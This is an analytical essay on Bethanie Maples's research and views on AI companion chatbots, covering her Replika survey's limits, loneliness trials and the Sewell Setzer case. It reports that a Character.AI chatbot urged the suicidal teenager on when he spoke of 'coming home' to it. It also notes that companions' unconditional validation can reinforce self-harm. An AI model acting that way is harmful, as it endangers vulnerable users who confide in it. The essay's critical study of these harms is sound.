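# Bethanie Maples on the benefits and risks of AI companions

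## Who Bethanie Maples is and the survey behind her views

Bethanie Maples is an education researcher and company founder from New Zealand. She studies AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants rather than for tasks. Her best-known work is a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, thirty of whom credited it with keeping them from suicide. Maples thinks that companions can ease loneliness and help at hours when no person is available, but that they also pose dangers to some of the same people. She explained these views most fully when the neuroscientist David Eagleman (2025) interviewed her for *What's the future of AI relationships?*, a March episode of his podcast.

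After degrees in science and arts at the University of Auckland, Maples spent five years at Google AI and at X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects, and worked on the AI inside Google Classroom, according to the university's October 2023 alumni profile, *Bethanie Maples*. She then took a master's degree at Stanford's Graduate School of Education and entered its doctoral programme in learning sciences and technology design. In an undated interview published by the school, also titled *Bethanie Maples*, she said she studied strong personal AI agents and their effect on human cognition. This meant developing and testing AI tutors and "learning companions". She told Eagleman that her interest in companions outside the classroom began with science fiction, and that she wanted to get out of the lab and talk to the people who already had the most interesting experiences with such agents.

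In March 2023 Maples launched Atypical AI, which builds generative AI for education, with US$4 million in early funding. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, joined its board. Two speaker biographies list Maples as founder and chief executive under the name Bethanie Drake-Maples. One is *Leadership Bio* (2024) from SEAMEO, the organisation of Southeast Asian education ministers, and the other is *Bethanie Drake-Maples* (undated) from the ASU+GSV Summit, an education-technology conference.

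### What counts as a companion, and how many people have one

Maples told Eagleman that a task-based assistant is there to serve the user, while a companion is there as a peer, and the user has no practical reason to start talking to it. Some companions come with a fixed character. Xiaoice, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014, has the persona of a teenage girl. Replika, made by the company Luka, lets users choose the name, gender and clothing of their agent. Maples's papers use the term "Intelligent Social Agents" for all of these.

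Her distinction is about how people use a product, and a single product can fall on both sides of it. She has talked to students who treat one Replika as a best friend, a journal and a tutor, and who also have sexual conversations with it. She said some of her colleagues ask Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant, deeply philosophical questions about themselves. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) likewise write that large language models in general increasingly provide companionship.

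This makes users hard to count. Maples told Eagleman it was "safe to say" that a billion people engage with AI companions in some way. Her rough estimate combined about 700 million reported downloads for Xiaoice, another hundred million or two for Replika and its competitor Character.AI together, and an unspecified number for smaller apps. Most of the billion is therefore Xiaoice downloads, which don't show how many people kept using the app.

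The published figures for Xiaoice are no more reliable. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports more than 660 million "active users" since the chatbot's launch, but defines these in a parenthesis as subscribed users, spread over more than 40 platforms such as WeChat. A person who subscribed in 2015 and never wrote again could still be in that total. *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, published at the start of the same year, reports more than 100 million unique users. The difference looks more like a change of definition than growth within a year. The earlier paper also reports 30 billion conversation turns, or about 300 per user over more than three years. At the reported average of 23 turns a session, that is around 13 sessions each.

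The large number had already appeared in Maples's research. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reported that Replika had almost 25 million users, and that Replika and Xiaoice together had "almost a billion active users". The radio programme Science Friday put worldwide downloads of companion chatbots at roughly half a billion. Maples's billion is best read as a generous guess at how many people had ever tried a companion by early 2025. The number who had something like a relationship with one must be far smaller, but none of these sources gives an estimate.

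Researchers disagree about how AI companions affect the social lives of people who keep talking to them. The displacement hypothesis is that companions replace human relationships and so increase loneliness. The stimulation hypothesis is that they help people form or improve human relationships. Researchers debated the same two hypotheses earlier about the internet and social media. Maples told Eagleman that she sees evidence for each, though about three times as many of her respondents reported stimulation as displacement.

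### How the survey worked

Maples and three Stanford co-authors collected their data in late 2021 and published the study in January 2024 in *npj Mental Health Research*, a Nature Portfolio journal. They emailed people chosen at random from a list of Replika users. Respondents had to be students aged 18 or older who had used the app for more than a month. The survey took 40 to 60 minutes, and everyone who finished it received a $20 gift card. About three quarters of the 1,006 respondents were in the United States. Most had incomes under $40,000, and the largest group had less than $20,000.

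The survey's numbers came from two standard questionnaires. The De Jong Gierveld Loneliness Scale measures emotional loneliness (the lack of a close bond) and social loneliness (the lack of a wider circle of people). The Interpersonal Support Evaluation List measures whether respondents believe others would be there if they needed advice, practical help or company.

The survey's findings about Replika's effects all came from 13 open questions, which respondents could skip. The questions covered what was going on in respondents' lives, what they believed Replika was, how connected they felt to it, what had come of using it and how it had affected their relationships with people. The researchers then sorted the answers into categories, or codes. They first coded ten respondents' answers and compared their schemes. They cut about a hundred codes to 50 and then to 30, testing each version on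 more respondents, and applied the final list to everyone. After 400 responses, they added three more codes and went back over the earlier answers. Finally, they scored another 35 respondents to check whether the coders agreed, and agreement was above 80% for all 21 codes in the published paper.

That check is weaker for rare answers. If 3% of respondents mention something, a sample of 35 will contain about one of them, and two coders who both overlooked that person would still agree perfectly. Maples and colleagues do not say whether their measure corrects for this. The problem is much smaller for common answers, such as calling Replika a friend.

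### What the students reported

On the loneliness scale, 90% of respondents were lonely, and 43% were severely or very severely lonely. Maples and colleagues compared the 90% with 53% of American college students in a 2022 national survey. The comparison is loose because the figures come from separate surveys and a quarter of the Replika users lived outside the United States, but the gap is wide enough that the respondents were very probably lonelier than most students. Only 7% mentioned feeling depressed, though the paper does not describe a depression questionnaire.

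On the support scale, 90% of the same respondents perceived medium to high social support. The loneliness and support scales measure different things, so a student could score high on both. For example, a student who has just moved to a new city may have parents who would send money and an old friend who would pick up the phone, but still eat dinner alone every night. The two scores were only loosely related. Outside the group of thirty, the correlation between them was −0.34, so differences in one accounted for only about 12% of the differences in the other. Maples and colleagues suspect that many respondents were either chronically lonely or going through a time of transition. They also raise the possibility that, for the thirty, talking to Replika had itself increased the feeling of being supported. If so, part of the support score would reflect the app rather than the people in the students'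 lives, and the survey can't separate the two.

Of the respondents, 63.3% described at least one benefit. The most common, reported by 501 people, was having a friend or companion that was always available, did not judge and could hold a conversation. Of those 501, 272 described no other benefit. Another 18.1% of the whole sample described something therapeutic, such as working through problems or processing emotions, and 23.6% described a positive change in how they acted or thought. One wrote that they handled stress in a relationship better because of Replika's advice. A quarter of respondents fell into more than one of these groups.

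These percentages are based only on what people chose to write. The 36.7% would include people who benefited but skipped the question, as well as people who found the app useless. Few respondents complained. One felt dependent on Replika for their mental health, two disliked its sexual conversations, and five said paid upgrades could make its mental health support unaffordable.

The respondents also had mixed views of what Replika was. About 90% described it as human-like, 81% as an intelligence and 62% as software, and only 14% held a single belief about it.

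### What the design cannot show

The survey collected self-reports at one point in time and had no control group. The paper's "comparison group" is the other 976 Replika users, so the data include no equally lonely people who did not use the app. The results therefore cannot show whether Replika made anyone less lonely than they would otherwise have been. They also cannot show whether loneliness or Replika use came first, and Maples and colleagues write that it is not clear whether loneliness drew the students to Replika.

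A more serious problem, at least for judging harm, is that the sample included only people who had kept the app for over a month. By then, people who found it upsetting or pointless had mostly left, as had anyone who got worse and quit. When Eagleman asked whether any respondents had moved closer to suicidal ideation (thinking about or planning suicide), Maples said that she had not seen it, but that reporting would be imperfect and that she had no information about people who had left Replika for any reason. The handful of complaints are therefore weak evidence of how often companions do harm. The paper also cautions that, because of selection bias, its positive findings need further study before anyone draws conclusions about efficacy.

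The invitation may have biased the sample further. 404 Media's May 2024 article *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* reports that a Replika user posted on Reddit a notice directly from the company inviting users to join "an amazing study about humans and artificial intelligence". People who like an app are more likely to open a message like that and spend most of an hour answering questions, even for $20.

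The Replika of late 2021 combined an early large language model with a good deal of hand-written material. Maples and colleagues mention both GPT-3 and GPT-4 in describing it, but OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023, so the students cannot have been using it. Replika also used scripted conversation trees to ask users about their lives and memories. Clinical psychologists from the University of California, Berkeley, had written scripts for common therapeutic exchanges, which grew into a library of 10,000 phrases. Keywords about depression, suicide or abuse triggered an immediate referral to a crisis line. Some of what the students valued may therefore have been the psychologists' work and not the model's, and the survey cannot distinguish the two. Current companions are far more fluent and may have none of those scripts, so the 2021 results could make them look worse or better than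 they are.

### Who had a stake in the results

The paper first appeared without a funding acknowledgement. About three weeks later, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) published an *Author Correction* thanking the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence for a seed grant. University grants commonly fund this kind of work, and the correction lists no other funder.

Maples's company, Atypical AI, is a less direct interest. It works in education and does not compete with Replika, and it launched more than a year after the survey closed, so it is very unlikely to have shaped the questions. But it existed by the time the paper came out, and a finding that students gain from close engagement with an AI helps anyone building AI for students. Maples made the connection herself in 2025, when she told Eagleman that people who build AI tutors and hope for deep engagement should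 remember how much richer companions are. Eagleman had introduced her to listeners only by her Stanford affiliation.

Luka, which had the most to gain from the study, used it to promote Replika. 404 Media found a post on Replika's Reddit forum, apparently from the company, announcing "Replika's first Stanford study" and presenting it as evidence that the app helps people live happier lives. Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder, discussed the findings on podcasts, especially those about suicide. In January 2024, the month the study was published, she announced Tomo, a mental health coaching app that 404 Media described as following from the study.

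404 Media called the paper "a glowing review" of Replika as a mental health tool. It mainly criticized the paper for overlooking years of reports from users who blamed the app for mental health crises, and for using data from before the company made disruptive changes to the chatbot in 2023. It also noted that Maples was chief executive of an AI company. She did not respond to its requests for comment.

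Luka deserves part of this criticism, because it used a survey of Replika's 2021 users to advertise its 2024 app. Maples and colleagues gave the date of their data and said clearly that Replika was not focused on therapy at the time. But their paper does not discuss the changes made to the app in 2023, before it was published, and a reader in January 2024 could easily have thought it described the app as it was then.

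## How she thinks companions can ease loneliness and distress

Maples points out that someone who feels desperate at four in the morning may have nobody awake to call. She told Eagleman that for some of her respondents, Replika was "a last line of defense" at such times. She thinks they listened when it advised them not to act in large part because it was in their pocket and did not judge them.

She also thinks that people in distress seldom go to a therapist first. They go to their best friend and ask that friend to act like an expert for the moment, knowing the friend isn't one. Similarly, people who come to a companion for entertainment can ask it for more expert help when something goes wrong, because a language model can take on that role too. Maples contrasted companions with Woebot, a therapy chatbot created by Alison Darcy, which she said has the right responses and the right controls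 but "relatively abysmally low usage". She added that a companion acting as an expert needs safeguards that refer people to a human expert.

Maples and colleagues cite figures indicating that two thirds of people with a known mental disorder never seek professional care, and that only 20% of students at some 350 American and Canadian institutions sought counselling in 2019. Many students hide suicidal thoughts, often because they fear stigma.

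People take their distress to companions, including people who say they came for something else. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. Of these users, 237 also donated chat histories. Only 11.8% of those surveyed chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, but users sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of the donated sessions. The figure was about the same for people who said they mainly wanted entertainment. Of the conversations in which users disclosed the most, 18% dealt with suicidal thoughts. The donors chose which chats to hand over, so the chat percentages may not hold for all users, but they fit Maples's account of how people come to confide in a companion.

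Her comparison with Woebot is about usage, though, not benefit. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, cite a randomised trial in which Woebot reduced depression symptoms by a little under half a standard deviation in two weeks. A companion with a much smaller benefit per person could do more good in total if it reached a hundred times as many people, but usage figures can't show whether its average effect is positive. But a mental health label guarantees little. The same review describes a test of 29 commercial mental health chatbots with simulated suicidal crises, and none responded adequately.

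### The way station and the mirror

Maples thinks people often start using a companion when their lives change, such as after a breakup or a move to a new city, and that it can serve as a temporary "way station" before they return to human company. Her example is an eighteen-year-old who has just moved to college and is struggling to fit in. The companion suggests where to go and how to make friends, and encourages the student beforehand. Meeting people is then less intense, because the student has already rehearsed it and has "a friend in their pocket" if it goes badly.

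One respondent described almost exactly this. She had been depressed and suicidal, had nobody else, and came to need her Replika. Then she became less depressed, made friends and no longer wanted it. Maples listed this kind of reversal, in which someone says the app saved their life and later finds it completely fake, among the things that had surprised her most. She compared it to dropping a friend who reminds you of a bad period.

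Maples thinks companions can help partly by acting as a mirror, a word her respondents used. Some gave Replika their own memories and held conversations with themselves, and a few were surprised by how aggressive they sounded. Others asked it to play a role. A student might tell a pretend teacher about lost homework or a basic misunderstanding, see that the question wasn't so stupid, and feel less anxious about asking the real teacher.

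In *Learning from Intelligent Social Agents as Social and Intellectual Mirrors*, Maples, Pea and Markowitz (2023) concluded that many users learned and developed by treating Replika as a social and cognitive mirror. In the later survey paper, Maples and her co-authors guess that this may be because users who see themselves in the agent credit it with their own intelligence, and so take its advice more seriously. They say this needs more research.

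I'd separate two things here.

People can learn from rereading their own angry messages to a companion, whatever it wrote back, and a diary might work just as well. Rehearsing a conversation with a teacher depends more on the software, because the companion has to react roughly as a real teacher would. One that accepts every excuse could leave a student worse prepared. The evidence that either use works comes from the respondents' own reports, and nobody checked with their teachers or partners.

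### The thirty students

Thirty of the 1,006 respondents (3%) wrote, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One, participant 184, wrote that at least once Replika had almost certainly been the only reason they did not take their own life.

The thirty were no lonelier than the other 976 and perceived similar social support, but 23% of them (7 people) reported feeling depressed, compared with 6% of the rest (59 people). The remaining 23 of the thirty did not mention depression, which is odd for people who had come close to suicide and suggests that these free-text answers missed much of the depression in both groups.

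They also tended to be younger, and more of them were full-time students. They were more likely to turn to academic counsellors for guidance, so they weren't simply people without human help. Twenty valued Replika as a friend, but this share was not significantly different from that of the other participants. Fourteen of the thirty (47%) described using it therapeutically, compared with about 17% of the others. Maples and colleagues suggest that an agent that doesn't judge its users may save lives even without therapeutic conversation. But their comparison suggests that the therapeutic conversations, some of which psychologists had scripted, mattered at least as much.

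When Eagleman asked in their interview about the death of a teenager who had used Character.AI, Maples said her work "has proven that AI companions can halt suicidal ideation". She and her co-authors were more cautious in the paper, where they acknowledged possible evidence to the contrary and called for further study.

Read charitably, her claim that companions *can* halt suicidal ideation means that it has happened at least once, and thirty people independently volunteering similar stories makes that quite plausible. But the stories don't prove it, because suicidal feelings can pass, and a person who talked to Replika through a terrible night can't know how the night would have gone without it. Replika's automatic referrals to a crisis line may also have led some of the thirty to a human who helped them. The paper also switches between two outcomes, stopping an attempt and halting suicidal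 ideation, though a person can hold back from an attempt while still thinking about suicide every day.

The 3% is also not a success rate, because the survey did not establish how many respondents had been suicidal while using Replika. Thirty people would be a remarkable share of forty, but much less so of three hundred. Elbarbary and colleagues rate the survey as a high concern for bias and suggest that 3% may be an upper bound on the direct benefit from commercial chatbots without clinical validation. But a direct question might have turned up more people with the same story, so the survey doesn't establish an upper bound. Their more useful evidence is a meta-analysis of 19 randomised trials of standalone mental health apps, which found a modest effect on depression and no significant pooled effect on suicidal ideation or self-injury. Those apps weren't companions, but the result is a reason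 to doubt that an app can easily reduce suicidal ideation.

### What the people who quit would add

Maples admitted to Eagleman that she had no data on people who quit Replika, and an invented example shows how much that matters. Suppose 1,000 lonely students install a companion, 400 are still using it a month later, and a survey reaches only those 400. The table gives two possible outcomes for the other 600.

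| Invented figures | Feel better | No change | Feel worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 who stayed and took the survey | 250 | 140 | 10 |
| 600 who quit, version A | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| 600 who quit, version B | 50 | 200 | 350 |

In both versions, 250 survey respondents feel better and 10 feel worse. Among all 1,000 students, 300 feel better in either version, but 60 feel worse in version A and 360 in version B. The survey therefore can't show whether the product mostly helps or mostly harms. Even data on all 1,000 students would lack a control group.

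The people missing from the survey could also include some whom the app helped. If the app works as a way station, as Maples describes, those it helps most will stop using it, some within the first month. So the bias could run in either direction, and a larger survey of the same kind would not fix it.

### Trials of companions against loneliness

Random assignment removes much of this problem, because the people who get a companion and those who don't are alike at the start. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, criticised the Replika survey for its likely selection effects and ran several experiments with a chatbot called Jessie.

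In one study, online participants spent 15 minutes chatting with a chatbot called Jessie, chatting with a person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the person. It rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among those who did nothing, and YouTube made no significant difference. The researchers excluded about half of their recruits for failing a comprehension check, but the results held when they included them.

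They then had people chat with Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, and 314 completed all seven days. Loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. A control group of 362, who only reported how lonely they felt, also became less lonely over the week, and the gap between the two groups did not widen. Chatting reduced loneliness by a similar amount each day, with no sign that the effect built up over time.

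A third experiment bears most directly on Maples's argument about friends and experts. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to act as a caring companion for some participants and as a formal assistant that offered help without emotion for others. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant. Participants rated how "heard" they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant, and this statistically accounted for much of the difference in loneliness. The experiment is good evidence that a companion's manner can ease loneliness for a short time. But the participants were paid adults with an average age of about 40, whom the researchers had not selected for being lonely, and they answered the questions minutes after the chat.

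A trial in China studied lonelier people for longer. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* that Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo randomly divided 120 severely lonely college students into two groups. One group used Replika under a detailed plan, which included regularly sharing their feelings and completing psychological assessments. The other had access to counselling and mental health events, and received extra attention from teachers. The Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months. It also had less social anxiety and more confidence in social situations, as we would expect if companions act as a way station.

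This is the strongest result in Maples's favour, because it lasted for months and the control group had real support. However, Hedrih notes that the students reported their own loneliness and probably knew which group the researchers hoped would improve. A student who follows a schedule of reflection set by researchers, as in this trial, may also get more from Replika than one who opens it whenever they feel bad, so the trial is better evidence for a supervised programme than for ordinary use of the app.

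Another trial tested new students, the group in Maples's example. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 296 first-semester students at a Canadian university to two weeks of chatting with a chatbot, chatting with a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing a short journal entry. In a summary of the study, Metko describes the chatbot, Sam, as designed to have the qualities of an ideal supportive friend. Chatting with a fellow student still helped more with loneliness, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. A university that wants to help new students make friends should probably introduce them to each other before buying them an AI companion. The trial doesn't address Maples's example of a student who needs support at four in the morning, when a fellow student would probably be asleep.

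### Whether companions replace people

Among the 976 Replika users outside the group of thirty, 23% described stimulation of their human relationships, 8% described displacement and 69% reported neither. Among the thirty, the figures were 37%, 13% and 50%, or about eleven, four and fifteen people, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The large share reporting neither is a bigger problem. Displacement is also hard to notice in yourself, since a student may remember a party Replika encouraged them to attend but overlook the evenings they stayed in to talk to it.

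Maples told Eagleman that she doesn't believe companions will truly displace "deep human connection at scale" and sees no evidence that they will. She argues partly from biology, saying the brain will never respond to a companion exactly as it does to a person we can smell and have learned to trust. She expects people to have one or two companions alongside their human relationships. Yet when Eagleman doubted that conversation alone could satisfy anyone completely, she told him he'd be surprised. Users post pictures of themselves on dates with their companions and announce that they have married them. She has also interviewed people who felt they were cheating on a spouse with a companion.

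These cases don't refute her claim, which is about what happens at scale. But the claim also covers only *deep* connection. A companion could leave a marriage or a close friendship intact and still take up time someone would have spent having lunch with a classmate. Those lunches may matter more to a lonely student who has no deep connections yet.

The Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, is less encouraging than the Replika survey. People who used the app mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users (regression coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The researchers also found this link when they identified companionship use from users' descriptions of their chatbots or from their chats. Heavier use was associated with higher well-being,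 but not among people who came mainly for companionship. Within that group, those who disclosed more about themselves had lower well-being. These last two patterns appeared only when the researchers classified users by the main purpose they reported.

In the paper, people with fewer close friends and relatives had lower well-being and were more likely to use the app for companionship. But the link between companionship use and lower well-being was about the same whatever the size of a person's network. So companionship did not appear to make up for having few friends, as Maples might hope it would, or to be especially bad for people with few friends. The university's summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), suggests the latter in its headline and presents the link as a finding about people with small social networks who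 seek emotional support. The summary also associates intense use by people with small networks with poor well-being, but in the paper's model, heavier use overall went with *higher* well-being, and more strongly so for people with smaller networks.

The study collected all of this data at one point in time. As its authors acknowledge, it can't show whether companions make people unhappy or unhappy people seek out companions.

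The same Stanford group later surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). The 439 included 108 people who had stopped using Character.AI, the group missing from Maples's data. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, once the researchers controlled for earlier well-being and current use. But people who used chatbots more at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The associations were small, with standardised coefficients of about −0.15 between chatbot use and time with people.

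The year-long data fit poorly with the idea that companions are usually a way station. People who used the app more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it, and they later used it more for companionship. Those who came mainly for companionship were no more likely than others to quit. Some of the 108 people who quit may have recovered, like Maples's respondent, but the study does not report why they left.

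The study is weaker evidence that companions displace human contact. The researchers measured time with other people only at the follow-up, when they also measured current chatbot use and well-being. Someone who had moved to a new city that year might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, which would produce the same pattern without any displacement. Maples thinks people tend to start using companions at times like this.

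## The dangers she sees for lonely, depressed and young users

Five months before the Eagleman interview, Maples sounded more worried about AI companions when she spoke to the columnist Kevin Roose. In The New York Times' *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen’s Suicide?* (2024), she called the market for companion apps "the Wild West". She said there was evidence of danger for depressed users, chronically lonely users and people going through change, as teenagers often are, though she didn't think AI companionship was "inherently dangerous".

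Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of Character.AI who said "I want to push this technology ahead fast", had predicted that companions would be very helpful to people who were lonely or depressed. Maples said much the same people were in danger.

Roose did not report what evidence Maples meant, and her own survey had found very little. Maples and colleagues cite a newspaper report about a man whose wife blamed his death on conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. Some earlier research had looked at emotional dependence, but De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) described it as purely anecdotal in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. Such evidence can show that companions sometimes harm vulnerable people, but not how often, or whether the same people would have done worse without one.

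### Helping and harming the same people

Maples's success stories involve the same kinds of people she warned about. The respondent who recovered and no longer wanted her Replika had been depressed and suicidal. The eighteen-year-old who rehearses making friends has just moved to college.

How long someone has been lonely can't fully explain which of the two outcomes they have. Maples told Eagleman that loneliness can last for years or can come with a change and pass, and her idea of a way station fits passing loneliness better. But she had told Roose that people going through change were also at risk.

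Depressed users can get the most help from companions and also face the most danger, as Maples claims. Suppose 100 depressed people and 100 contented people start using a companion. Among the depressed people, 30 end up much better and 10 much worse, compared with 3 much better and 1 much worse among the contented people.

A companion can also help a user at first and harm her later. A student who talks to one through a terrible night may be safer for it. But if she does this every bad night for a year, she may stop calling the friend who would have noticed she was getting worse.

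Maples's respondents valued a companion that was always there and did not judge them. Sanford (2025), in *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix*, interviewed Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who runs a Stanford laboratory for mental health innovation. Vasan thinks this constant, undemanding attention can reinforce rumination and compulsive behaviour in people with depression or anxiety. In her example, a depressed user confides that they are harming themselves and the companion answers, "I support you no matter what." That reply can harm this user, though a student ashamed of a failed exam might need to hear it.

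Maples's position is consistent but hard to apply. A school counsellor who accepts it still can't tell whether a lonely student should keep the app or delete it, and Maples gave no test for this in either interview.

Asking students whether they like their companion seems less useful to the counsellor than asking whether they see more or fewer people than before, need the companion less as the months pass, and still go to a person when something is seriously wrong. But depression makes people withdraw whether or not they use a companion, so even these signs could mislead. To find out which ones work, researchers would have to measure people's loneliness and depression first, give companions to only some of them, and see who got better or worse.

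### The death of Sewell Setzer

Roose's column was about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, who died by suicide in February 2024. He had downloaded Character.AI the previous April and become attached to a chatbot modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Some of their chats were romantic or sexual, and in others the chatbot acted as a friend. He gave up basketball, got into trouble at school and spent his evenings alone in his room. His parents arranged for him to see a therapist, and after five sessions he was diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder, but he preferred to talk to the chatbot.

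In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. She accused the company of giving teenagers lifelike companions without proper safeguards.

Setzer wrote in his journal that he liked staying in his room because he began to detach from reality there, and that he felt "more at peace" and "just happier". In a survey that measured only happiness, he might well have counted as someone the chatbot helped.

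In March 2025, Eagleman asked Maples how she interpreted the case. She said that, to the best of her knowledge, the chatbot had not told Setzer to kill himself. As she understood the complaint, the chatbot had not said no firmly enough when he brought up suicide in various ways, and his mother had not known about his attachment to it.

The published chats support the first point only in the narrow sense that the chatbot did not tell Setzer in plain words to kill himself. But the column that quoted Maples also printed their last exchange, in which he asked what it would think if he came home to it right then, and it asked him to. Barron (2025), in *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself*, later published many more of the chats. When Setzer used words such as "suicide", the chatbot often tried to dissuade him, but when he wrote about coming to join it, it urged him on. Another chatbot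 on the app, which played a therapist, pleaded with him and suggested that he talk to family or friends or contact a suicide hotline.

A language model predicts a likely continuation of the text it receives, and in a love story "coming home" usually leads to a reunion. The founders of Character.AI had reason to know about this problem. Before leaving Google, they led work on a chatbot called Meena, and former employees told Barron that suicide was a major worry on that project. The engineers could get the right response to an explicit statement about suicide, but had much more trouble with the indirect language that suicidal people often use.

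Replika had a similar weakness in 2021, when its crisis referrals depended on keywords and would probably have missed a student who wrote only about going home. Maples's description of Replika as a last line of defence warrants caution, because her survey could not have included anyone who died after Replika failed to recognise that they were suicidal.

Maples was right that Garcia didn't know about her son's attachment, but his parents had been paying attention. They had his passcode, limited his screen time and searched his social media accounts. Garcia had never heard of Character.AI until a detective found it on his phone.

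The chats can't show whether Setzer would have lived without the app, just as the thirty students' stories can't prove that Replika kept them alive. Still, a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager whenever he speaks in metaphor is dangerous, whatever other problems Setzer had.

The lawsuit did not go to trial, so no jury heard Character.AI's argument that its chatbots' words are speech protected by the First Amendment. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) reported that the two companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits on undisclosed terms, and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. In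 February, *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) still described the settlements as likely rather than complete. By October, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described Garcia's suit as settled.

### Dependence on a companion

The complaints in Maples's survey were far milder. At most eight of the 1,006 respondents complained about dependence, sexual conversations or the cost of upgrades. Maples and her colleagues saw no clear pattern of harm, but they wrote that these isolated cases raised concerns about possible long-term effects on mental health.

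The single report of dependence is hard to weigh because dependence can look a lot like what other respondents praised, having a friend who was always available. The woman who recovered and lost interest in her Replika had also needed it for a while. Needing a companion does less harm if the need fades and the product stays available and affordable until then.

De Freitas and colleagues list Replika's subscription at $19.99 a month, or about $70 a year, for features such as voice calls and the choice of a partner or mentor. That could be a real expense for the largest group of Maples's respondents, whose income was less than $20,000 a year. Maples told Eagleman that the people she had interviewed who felt they were cheating on a spouse with a companion also worried about losing the companion.

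Another survey shows more clearly how strongly some users feel. De Freitas, who also led the experiments with the chatbot Jessie, and his colleagues asked 101 members of Replika's Reddit forums to rate their relationships. The members rated Replika above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, and below only a close family member. Most of them paid for a subscription, and people who join a forum about an app are likely to be its keenest users. The ratings therefore describe Replika's committed users, who also have the most to lose if the app changes.

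### When Replika changed

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexually inappropriate content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without warning them. Companions that had flirted and exchanged sexual messages now replied, "let's change the subject."

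By one earlier estimate, about half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Many took the change as a rejection by a partner. Users wrote about heartbreak and being in crisis, and moderators of Replika's main Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March the company let people who had signed up before February return to the earlier version.

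De Freitas and colleagues compared 12,793 posts on Replika's Reddit forums from before and after the update.

| Reddit posts | 1 January to 2 February 2023 | 3 to 28 February 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts with mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

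Negative posts rose from about a quarter of the total to more than a third. The researchers found no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal of erotic roleplay very probably caused most of this anger and distress. The damage to mental health is harder to judge, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "I feel alone", which don't always indicate illness. Of 100 posts on serious mental health themes that they read by hand, 34 explicitly described mental health struggles and 32 blamed changes to Replika. Upset users also had more reason to post than contented ones, so these figures don't measure what share of all users suffered.

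In a later experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 320 users of various companion apps to imagine different outcomes of an update, then asked how much they would mourn on a 100-point scale. The average was about 8 for users who imagined that their companion hadn't changed and 51 for those who imagined that it had turned cold and rejected them. It was 39 if the company let them return to the old version. Because the assignment was random, the results show that the imagined coldness caused the higher ratings. They don't show how long real users grieve or whether they become depressed.

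Even improvements could upset people. In another experiment, users imagined that their companion could now talk to thousands more people and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Their average mourning score was 40, compared with 14 for those who imagined no change.

404 Media cited this history in criticizing Maples's survey, whose data were more than a year older than the update. It also quoted a user who said that Replika had really helped with depression until one day it began talking about sexual violence. Maples would have recorded a benefit if she had surveyed that user a month before this happened.

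The age of the data weakens any advice based on the students' reports, even if the reports are accurate, because a student who relies on a companion in a crisis is relying on a company not to change it. Maples and her co-authors did not return to their respondents in 2023, so their data can't show whether the update most hurt the students who had relied on Replika most.

Maples has made no known public statement about sudden changes to companions or about companies using them to manipulate users. When she spoke with Eagleman, the closest she came was saying that she had no companion herself because the company would own her data.

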